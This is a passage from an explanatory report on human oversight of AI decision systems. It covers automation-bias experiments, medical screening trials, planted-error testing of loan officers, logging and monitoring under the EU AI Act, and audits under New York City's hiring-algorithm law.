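The generic system seems to have reduced gender bias only because its bias toward men offset the professionals' bias toward women. A team that checked only the average gender gap might have concluded that a discriminatory system was working well.

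The nationality results are worse for human oversight. The professionals did not resist the generic system's preference for Germans, and German professionals who used the fair system still preferred Germans. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it, so the systems did not help them to discriminate more precisely.

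The professionals' accounts did not reliably reflect what they had done. They rated the two systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them one was unfair. Those who said they relied on the system were no more likely to have followed it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

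The professionals also chose badly. Without AI, bankers got back about 109 points on a loan of 100, no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Those with the generic system got back 110, but would have got 120 if they had always followed it. The 120 figure is probably too high, because the researchers did not test the system on a separate set of applicants. The tasks were also artificial, with only a few euros at stake, so the effects may differ in size at a real bank. Even so, the experiment gives lenders good reason to measure bias in the final decisions as well as in the model's outputs.

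### People and AI deciding together

Adding a person to an AI system often makes its decisions less accurate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks where people had to decide something, while tasks where they created something showed gains. The combination did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but it beat the people when they were better than the AI.

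An invented example in *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, helps explain why. A hospital's AI tool correctly diagnoses 90 percent of patients, and its doctors correctly diagnose 80 percent. If every diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctors', the tool and the doctor will disagree on about 26 of every 100 patients. The tool will be right in about 18 of those cases and the doctor in about eight.

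If the doctor overrides the tool in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they correct four errors and create nine, which lowers accuracy from 90 to 85 percent. Overriding the tool improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, but the doctor is right in fewer than a third of the disagreements. The doctor therefore needs some way to recognise when to trust their own judgement over the tool's. A better tool makes this harder, because it leaves fewer errors to find among more correct answers.

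The meta-analysis compares people working with AI against the better of the two working alone, which is a harder standard to beat than people alone. In-Mind notes that when AI is more accurate than people, those who use it can still make slightly better decisions than they would unaided. Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. An overseer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but prevents the most harmful errors may be worth having, and an average across many kinds of task can't show whether a particular overseer does that.

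### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In one experiment, clinicians working with an AI system detected torn knee ligaments more accurately than either the clinicians or the system alone. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's diagnosis and once without it, in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2 percent without AI and 96.4 percent with it. The system alone was right about 91 percent of the time.

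The averages hide some harm. The table divides the clinicians' 8,000 readings by whether the system was right.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of readings | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Clinicians right without AI | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| Clinicians right with AI | 99.3% | 67.0% |

The clinicians caught 67 percent of the system's errors and overturned fewer than 1 percent of its right diagnoses. But when the system was wrong, they did about 10 percentage points worse than they had without it. In 132 readings, they made the right diagnosis on their own, then switched to the system's wrong one. These cases made up 45.5 percent of the remaining errors. In later interviews, the clinicians denied that the system had misled them.

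The screen showed how reliable the system's diagnosis was likely to be, which may explain why the clinicians did so well. Nearly all the benefit came from scans where the system's confidence was very high. When its estimated probability of a tear was between about 5 and 53 percent, clinicians were less accurate with its advice than without it. The researchers estimated that hiding the advice on the riskiest scans would reduce the number of misled diagnoses by 41.7 percent. They calculated this by recombining answers from the two rounds, without testing it with clinicians, and they had used the same answers to decide which advice to hide, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

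An experiment with mammograms had a much worse result. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
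|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists accepted or failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. According to the review, the figures can't be applied directly to hospitals because no real product was involved. Radiologists may also be easier to sway when choosing among several ratings than when deciding whether a ligament is torn.

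Warning people does not reliably solve the problem. Another review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. Enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, may therefore not be enough.

### Caseworkers and risk scores

Evidence from welfare and criminal justice is also mixed. In-Mind cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova as a promising example of oversight. The study examined staff at a US child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. Some of the scores they saw were wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

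The same article cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen as evidence that people can add errors to outputs that were accurate or fair. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. They did worse than the risk tool even when they could see its predictions, and they responded to its scores differently for Black and white defendants. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so the experiment can't show how a judge would behave.

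A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with the score. Reading a letter about a recent illness, or telephoning the applicant, may give the officer information that was not in those inputs.

### A trial in which AI decides how many people look

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

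The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Screening may have missed these cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
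| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI reduced the number of mammogram readings by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The article overstates the evidence when it presents a 12 percent fall in interval cancers as established. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a likely range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a fall or a rise. The trial aimed to show that AI was not more than 20 percent worse, and it did, because the top of the range was below 1.20.

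The higher sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening (338 with AI and 262 without). There were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93). Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that a real benefit is more likely because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

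MASAI tested whether radiologists and the AI together found cancers. That is more useful to patients than knowing how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes, which the trial did not measure. The arrangement worked like a deferral rule, except that a person still read every scan. The trial therefore doesn't support a design in which nobody sees the cases the model is confident about, as with most of the lender's applications.

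The result also comes from one version of one product, used by fairly experienced radiologists in one country. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so they could not check whether the benefit was equal across ethnic groups. A software update could change whose scans get a second reader. In the comparison of versions, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening and the older one to 87.1 percent. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so a rule like MASAI's would have sent most of those to a single radiologist.

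### Whether overseers lose their skills

Overseers can catch an AI's errors only if they can judge cases themselves, and relying on AI might weaken that ability. A 2025 study from Poland compared colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, before and after doctors began using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

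A separate trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
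|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed measurably better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian results make a large loss less likely but do not rule out a moderate one. For experienced doctors, the likely range includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Most doctors did only about 100 to 300 examinations with the AI, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer after it was removed. Habits that take years to form would not show up in such a trial. Beginners may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports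 that training with AI improved doctors' later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

Loan officers might lose their skills faster or slower than doctors because the work is so different. A lender can measure any decline by having officers judge some files each year without seeing the model's score, then comparing the results with their earlier ones. It should take the first measurement before introducing the model, because it can't get a baseline afterwards.

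### Green's case against relying on oversight

The researcher Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that current rules requiring human oversight are harmful. He says they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues) that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules provide no protection. Green argues that the rules also let an agency justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. When the algorithm then harms someone, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the decision rather than on the agency or the software company.

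Some laws strengthen the incentive to add a person for show. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, according to Wilson and colleagues. A company could have reduced its liability by saying its system had a "human in the loop". The public may also be too easily reassured. In-Mind reports that many studies have found people are more comfortable with AI when a person is involved, and that even a purely symbolic role can have this effect.

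Supporters of human oversight accept much of this criticism. In-Mind's article calls the AI Act's approach "empirically naïve", but recommends giving overseers a defined purpose and suitable working conditions, and treating them as one safeguard among several. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both the provider and the deployer be accountable.

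Green is closer to these critics than it may appear. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts an algorithm. They disagree mainly about what to do until that evidence exists. Green would make the agency wait, whereas the AI Act lets a provider sell a system with oversight measures that it has designed but not necessarily tested on people.

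The experiments support Green's view that nobody should take effective oversight for granted, but not the stronger claim that people can't provide it, since the clinicians reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the system's errors. His warning about flawed systems still matters when overseers do fairly well. If the lender's officers correct 280 of the 700 errors among the uncertain cases, 1,270 of the model's 1,550 errors remain, and the officers add 65 of their own. The lender should therefore decide whether the model is good enough to use before relying on people to correct it.

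### Planting errors in normal work

The most direct way to test oversight is to plant known errors in the overseers' normal work and count how many they correct. With invented applicants, the lender's test could run as follows:

1. The team copies mistakes that the model has really made, such as refusing a self-employed applicant whose accounts show a steady income, and changes the personal details. Experienced officers who won't take part in the test confirm the right answer.
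2. It adds files on which the model is right. Without them, it could not measure wrongful reversals, because the lender doesn't know which of its live refusals are correct.
3. It makes two versions of each file, identical except that one applicant belongs to group A and the other to group B. No officer sees both.
4. It feeds the files into the ordinary queue over several weeks. Officers know that the lender runs such tests, but not when or with which files.
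5. It gives the same files, without the model's score, to a separate set of officers.
6. It counts an error as caught only if the final decision is right. An officer who adds a worried note and then confirms the refusal has not caught it.

Oversight tests can also use errors the real system has made instead of ones the team invents. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists with commercial software, choosing brain scans so that the AI had made at least one false finding in half of them.

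Suppose the lender plants 60 files with errors and 150 with correct outputs. The officers who see the scores spend 21 hours on them, at six minutes per file. About 29 percent of the planted files contain an error, which is close to the 31 percent in the officers' real queue (742 of 2,400), so the test doesn't make errors noticeably more common than usual.

### Reading the result

The officers correct 24 of the 60 errors, a catch rate of 40 percent. The margin of error is:

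1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) = 0.124

The true rate therefore probably lies between about 28 and 52 percent. The table adds invented results for the other measures.

| | Result | Likely range | Pass mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors corrected | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28–52% | At least 60% |
| Right outputs overturned | 9 of 150 (6%) | 2–10% | At most 10% |
| Errors corrected, group A | 15 of 30 (50%) | 32–68% | – |
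| Errors corrected, group B | 9 of 30 (30%) | 14–46% | – |

The officers fail the first pass mark, and chance is unlikely to explain the result because the whole range is below 60 percent. If they had corrected 33 errors, the range would have been 42 to 68 percent, and the lender would have needed more files to decide. The formula also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If five officers saw all the errors, one careless officer could account for a fifth of the results, and the real uncertainty would be greater.

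Comparing these results with those of the officers who worked without scores can show what went wrong. If the officers without scores judged 45 of the 60 files correctly, the files contained enough evidence, and the score probably drew the officers who saw it away from that evidence. The lender could then try hiding the score until officers have made a provisional decision. If they judged only 25 correctly, the files were hard to judge with or without AI. Changing the screen would do little good, and officers would need better documents or a chance to speak to the applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove. This comparison helps because a low catch rate alone could also mean that the files were hard to judge.

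The gap between the groups is 20 points, but its likely range is −4 to 44, so it could be due to chance. The lender would need about 90 errors in each group to have an 80 percent probability of detecting a real gap of this size. It could build up that number over several rounds.

If officers correct wrongful refusals less often for one group than another, human oversight can undo part of the bias correction, so such a difference would be worth the effort to confirm. The lender's less discriminatory model approves 89 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 85 percent in group B. Suppose officers reviewed every refusal and approved half of the wrongly refused applicants in group A but only 30 percent of those in group B. The approval rates would rise to 94.5 and 89.5 percent. Both groups would gain, but the gap in approval rates would grow from 4 points to 5, the most that the lender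 and its supplier allow.

The lender should use the results to judge the oversight arrangement, not the individual officers. With 20 officers, each would see about three planted errors, far too few to show whether an officer who missed them was careless or unlucky. Blaming individuals would also repeat the practice Green criticises, since managers choose the workload, the screen and the information in the file.

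### How checklists and laboratory tests mislead

A checklist takes much less work than a planted-error test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives example items: the overseer has been told about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button. Each item can be met even if the overseer never corrects an error. Before the knee-scan experiment, the researchers showed clinicians examples of the system's wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on it completely. The clinicians would have passed a checklist on awareness, but when they had been right on their own and the system was wrong, they switched to its answer about a quarter of the time.

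Because Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight, an organisation can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

Laboratory tests measure behaviour, but in unusual conditions. Participants may be more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon because they know someone is watching, or less careful because they know a mistake will hurt nobody. Errors are also often far more common than in real work. In the mammogram experiment, for example, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. People who see errors that often may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop looking. Since some of these conditions may improve performance and others may worsen it, subtracting a few points can't correct a laboratory result.

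Experimental results may not carry over from one workplace to another either, and good experiments require expertise that a small company may lack. *How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That is too lenient for a high-risk system, because a checklist can give a clear pass to officers who miss 60 percent of the errors. A checklist is more useful as a preliminary step, since there is little point in planting errors if the override button doesn't work.

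Planted errors include only mistakes that the team already knows how to recognise, so officers who catch every wrong income figure may still miss a new kind of failure after a software update. Officers may also learn to spot the invented applicants, perhaps because the fake credit files contain no old addresses. If the catch rate suddenly improves, the lender should repeat the test with newly designed files before concluding that the officers have improved.

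## Logging, monitoring and auditing the system in use

Planted errors show how officers handle invented files, but an applicant, a court or an auditor will ask about a specific real decision. They may ask months later, after the lender has replaced the model and the officer has left, and the lender can then answer only from records it made at the time.

### Following one refused application

The small additive model gave the earlier applicant, with two missed payments on record and a debt share of 45 percent, a 43 percent chance of repaying. The lender approves at 60 percent. In this invented case, the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name.

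| Step | What happens | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Every field is present and plausible, so the software misses the mistaken identity | Each value, its source and date, and the result of each check |
| Score | The model calculates 43 percent, which means a refusal | Model version, threshold, inputs exactly as the model received them, and score |
| Deferral | The model is 57 percent confident, below the 75 percent limit, so the case goes to an officer | Version of the rule, and whether the case came from the rule or the random sample |
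| Overseer | The officer provisionally refuses, sees the score and confirms | Documents and screens the officer opened, in order and with times, both decisions, and the reason |
| Notice of reasons | The letter names the missed payments, then the debt | The letter as sent, and the calculated contributions behind it |
| Appeal | The applicant disputes the missed payments | The date, the grounds, the evidence, and who reviewed it |
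| Correction | A second officer removes the false record and runs the model again | Old and new values, both scores, and everyone the lender told |

Without the missed payments, the score rises to 73 percent. That is enough for approval but below the 75 percent confidence limit, so the second officer makes the final decision. The lender should rescore the application with the original model version, because otherwise it can't tell whether the new data or a new model changed the result. It should also search for other applicants whom the credit bureau may have matched wrongly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for developers, therefore includes one about whether staff can search the logs during an investigation.

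The overseer's row needs the most thought. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. For example, the entry "officer 14 confirmed refusal at 10:20" doesn't show whether the officer could see the credit report. A list of the documents the officer opened would show that, but it wouldn't prove that the officer read them.

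It is easy to leave the model version out of a log. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, treats a log as defective if it has no link to the system's version, if staff write it by hand, or if it covers only a sample of cases. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the Act does not define how to prove which version was running. One practical method is to store a hash of the model file with every decision. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes.

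### The draft logging standard

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) quotes the article's three purposes for these logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. Neither the Act nor the GDPR specifies a log format that would serve all three purposes.

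The draft standard prEN 18229-1, which CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. An expected change that does not happen also counts, such as when a lender's software fails to send a letter it should have sent. The draft's examples of events include changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality.

Its definition of traceability requires only that the logs allow a provider or an authority to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording why an officer agreed with a refusal, so the lender needs the overseer's row of the table for its own purposes.

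Under the draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability based on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The contents list of DIN's June 2026 edition also has headings on reassessing which events to log, protecting logs, and recording who reviewed a biometric match. Much of the technical specification is in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European draft connects that standard to the Act, and that neither text was final in June 2026.

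### Keeping enough without keeping everything

The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but a borrower may default after two years, and a pattern of wrongful refusals in a small group may take as long to become visible. Keeping logs for longer can conflict with the GDPR, which forbids organisations to hold more personal data than they need or to keep them longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists deletion policies and full version histories under the same record-keeping requirement, which leaves each organisation to reconcile them.

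The lender can reduce the conflict by splitting the record into three stores, each with its own deletion date. The first holds the score, threshold, model version and officer's action under a code instead of a name. The second holds the application, and the third holds any ethnicity data, which the lender must delete as Article 4a requires. Once the application file is deleted, nobody can fully reconstruct the decision, because a hash can prove that a file is unchanged but can't restore it. A sensible starting point is therefore to keep the file for as long as the applicant can bring a claim.

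Detailed logs also contain personal data about the officers. A record of every document they open could easily become a tool for ranking staff by speed, which would discourage careful reviews.

### Longer logs for language models and agents

A scoring model usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so the lender can check an old decision by running the model again. A language model may answer differently when run again, and the lender may not be able to get the old version from the supplier, so the lender has to store the full instructions, the documents supplied, the settings and the answer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* adds that the log should show each call to an outside model, the response and the model version that produced it. These records can contain whole CVs or bank statements, which makes the privacy problem worse.

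Using agents greatly increases the number of actions to log. If the lender's agent takes 30 actions per application, 10,000 applications produce 300,000 actions. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take different steps each time it repeats a task. When several agents share the work, no single log contains the complete decision, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). That paper proposes a common protocol for tracing work between agents but leaves its formal specification for later. In the meantime, the lender can give each application a case number that every agent must attach to every action.

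The agent's written reasoning belongs in the log too, but only as another output, not as a reliable record of why the agent acted.

### Watching inputs and error rates

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* observes that organisations typically audit a system once, at launch, and rarely monitor it afterwards. Two widely used fairness toolkits encourage this because each reports on a single moment. A dashboard that tracks only overall accuracy can show no problem while the gap between groups grows.

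Input drift means that current applicants differ from those in the development data. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index, which divides an input into bands and adds up, over all the bands:

(share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

A common rule of thumb treats a total below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose debts rise sharply in group B and stay the same in group A:

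| Debt as a share of income | All applicants, before | All applicants, now | Group B, before | Group B, now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 30 percent | 50% | 42% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 to 45 percent | 30% | 31% | 30% | 35% |
| Over 45 percent | 20% | 27% | 20% | 55% |
| Index | | 0.04 | | 1.01 |

The overall index doesn't reveal that group B's finances have changed completely. The figure for group B doesn't show that the model is wrong, since the model may score the larger debts correctly. The model can also be wrong when the index is stable. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same data as before may be less likely to repay.

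Error rates would answer the question more directly, but defaults take months or years to appear, and the lender never learns whether most refused applicants would have repaid. Selection rates are available immediately but are noisy. If the 10,000 applications arrive evenly over a year, about 167 a month come from group B, and the margin of error on that group's monthly approval rate is about 7 percentage points. Checking every month also creates false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites a method that controls false alarms over repeated checks.

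Explanations can deteriorate too. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection model that stayed 98.46 percent accurate for a year. By the end, 23 percent of all its decisions and 62 percent of the highest-risk ones lacked an explanation that met the paper's quality threshold. Pathak devised the quality score, which is lower when SHAP and LIME disagree, although they can disagree without either being wrong. The lender would learn more from repeating its fidelity tests on a fresh sample of letters each quarter than from this score.

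### Override rates and appeals

An override rate near zero may mean that the model is good, or that the officer is not paying attention, gets easy cases, fears criticism or finds the override form too long. A moderate rate is no easier to interpret. The two officers below each review 240 uncertain cases, and the model is wrong in 74 of them.

| | Careful officer | Officer who overrides at random |
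|---|---:|---:|
| Overrides | 38 | 38 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 12 |
| Right decisions reversed | 8 | 26 |
| Net errors removed | 22 | −14 |

Two officers can both have an override rate of 16 percent, even though one improves the lender's decisions and the other makes them worse. Chance alone could also put such an officer's observed rate anywhere between about 11 and 20 percent. The rate is more useful as a reason to investigate. If it drops in the month when the queue doubles, and the logs show officers opening fewer documents, workload is a likely cause. Only cases with known answers, such as planted errors, can show whether the overrides are right.

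Appeals bring in information that neither the model nor the officer had. A successful appeal is good evidence of a mistake in that case, and several with the same cause can reveal a faulty data source. But if 100 of the 2,490 refused applicants appeal and 30 win, the lender can't conclude that 30 percent of all its refusals are wrong, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. A lack of complaints about the model's logic doesn't show that the logic is sound, either. In the FCA's experiment, people found a false record far more often than they noticed that the algorithm had ignored relevant facts.

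If almost no appeals succeed, the reviewers may simply be confirming the first decision. The lender can test this by giving a random sample of rejected appeals to officers who don't know the earlier outcome. It should also compare how often each group appeals, since a confusing letter may discourage the people with the most to gain.

When monitoring reveals a serious incident, Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider and the authorities. The lender should decide in advance which lesser signals will trigger an investigation and which will stop the model.

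### How an update can undo earlier tests

Bias and explanation test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. The lender's less discriminatory model approves 89 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 85 percent in group B. If the supplier retrains it and the new version approves 42 more creditworthy people in group A and 42 fewer in group B, accuracy stays at 84.5 percent, but the gap between the approval rates grows from 4 points to 7.7. A net shift of 84 decisions in 10,000 has put the model over the 5-point limit.

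*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* cites research in which models retrained on all past data developed different patterns of fairness from models retrained on only the latest batch. Updates can also change the main reason given in a refusal letter, particularly if the supplier replaces the background data used to generate the explanations. Officers who have learned where the old model fails may look for the new model's errors in the wrong places.

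Before releasing an update, the team should run both versions on the same cases and examine every decision that changes. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) cites evidence that some bias corrections change many more decisions than necessary. It proposes updates that change few predictions, in ways people can describe. Such updates might spare experts from repeating all their tests, but the lender should still repeat the bias test every time, since it takes little work once the test cases exist.

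An update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Certain deployers must separately assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and update that assessment when it goes out of date. The European Commission says this duty begins on 2 December 2027, and it is consulting on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

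### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

An outside auditor can look for problems that an organisation would rather not find. The AI Act doesn't generally require one for credit scoring or hiring systems, whose providers can assess themselves. New York City requires one for hiring tools under Local Law 144, which was enacted in 2021 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* sets out the main duties. An employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been given notices.

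The auditor, who must be independent, calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If half of each group scores above the median, every ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth might still see almost nobody from one group.

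The law sets no minimum ratio, and it leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with the same software can have different duties.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A missing report doesn't prove a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have kept a bad result private because publishing it could invite a discrimination claim. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many employers are failing to comply, which is the problem the title refers to.

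*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, in a search that ended in November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the limit in the four-fifths rule. The true share could be higher, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where audits gave the number of people with missing data, the paper calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those people belonged to the group in question, compared with 28 percent if they resembled the other applicants.

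Some audits had little connection to real hiring. In at least one, the auditor used scores from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one, without a version number to show whether the tool had changed.

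In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had relied on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two in the two years under review. That is poor evidence that employers complied, because 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had also found only one problem in 32 published audits, in which the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems.

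DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more staff, a new data analysis division and a more aggressive approach that extends to algorithmic decisions. However, its agreement does not guarantee that it will act on the recommendations. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the comptroller found the city had only partly carried out earlier recommendations about its own use of AI.

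The lender can avoid several of these weaknesses in its contract with an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 leaves open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect, and whether they examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. The lender should require the audit to cover its own recent applicants, a named model version and the final decisions, including overrides. The auditor should also choose refusals at random and try to reconstruct them. If it can reconstruct all 59 in a sample of 59, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the records are incomplete (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

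### What compliance costs

Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ widely. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It expected deployers to spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated the same year that a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000. Much of the difference arises because the think tank included the cost of building a quality management system from scratch, although some companies already have one. Both estimates predate the final law.

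Judging by the lender's own figures, the Commission's estimate for oversight seems low for a business of this size. Reviewing 2,400 cases a year at six minutes each takes 240 hours, or €9,600 if an officer's time costs €40 an hour. That excludes training, appeals, planted-error tests and log storage. Amsterdam spent more than €500,000 on Smart Check, but that total covers development as well as safeguards.

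New York's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer much more. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Nobody knows whether their applicants benefited, because no law requires those employers to publish the selection rates of their human recruiters.
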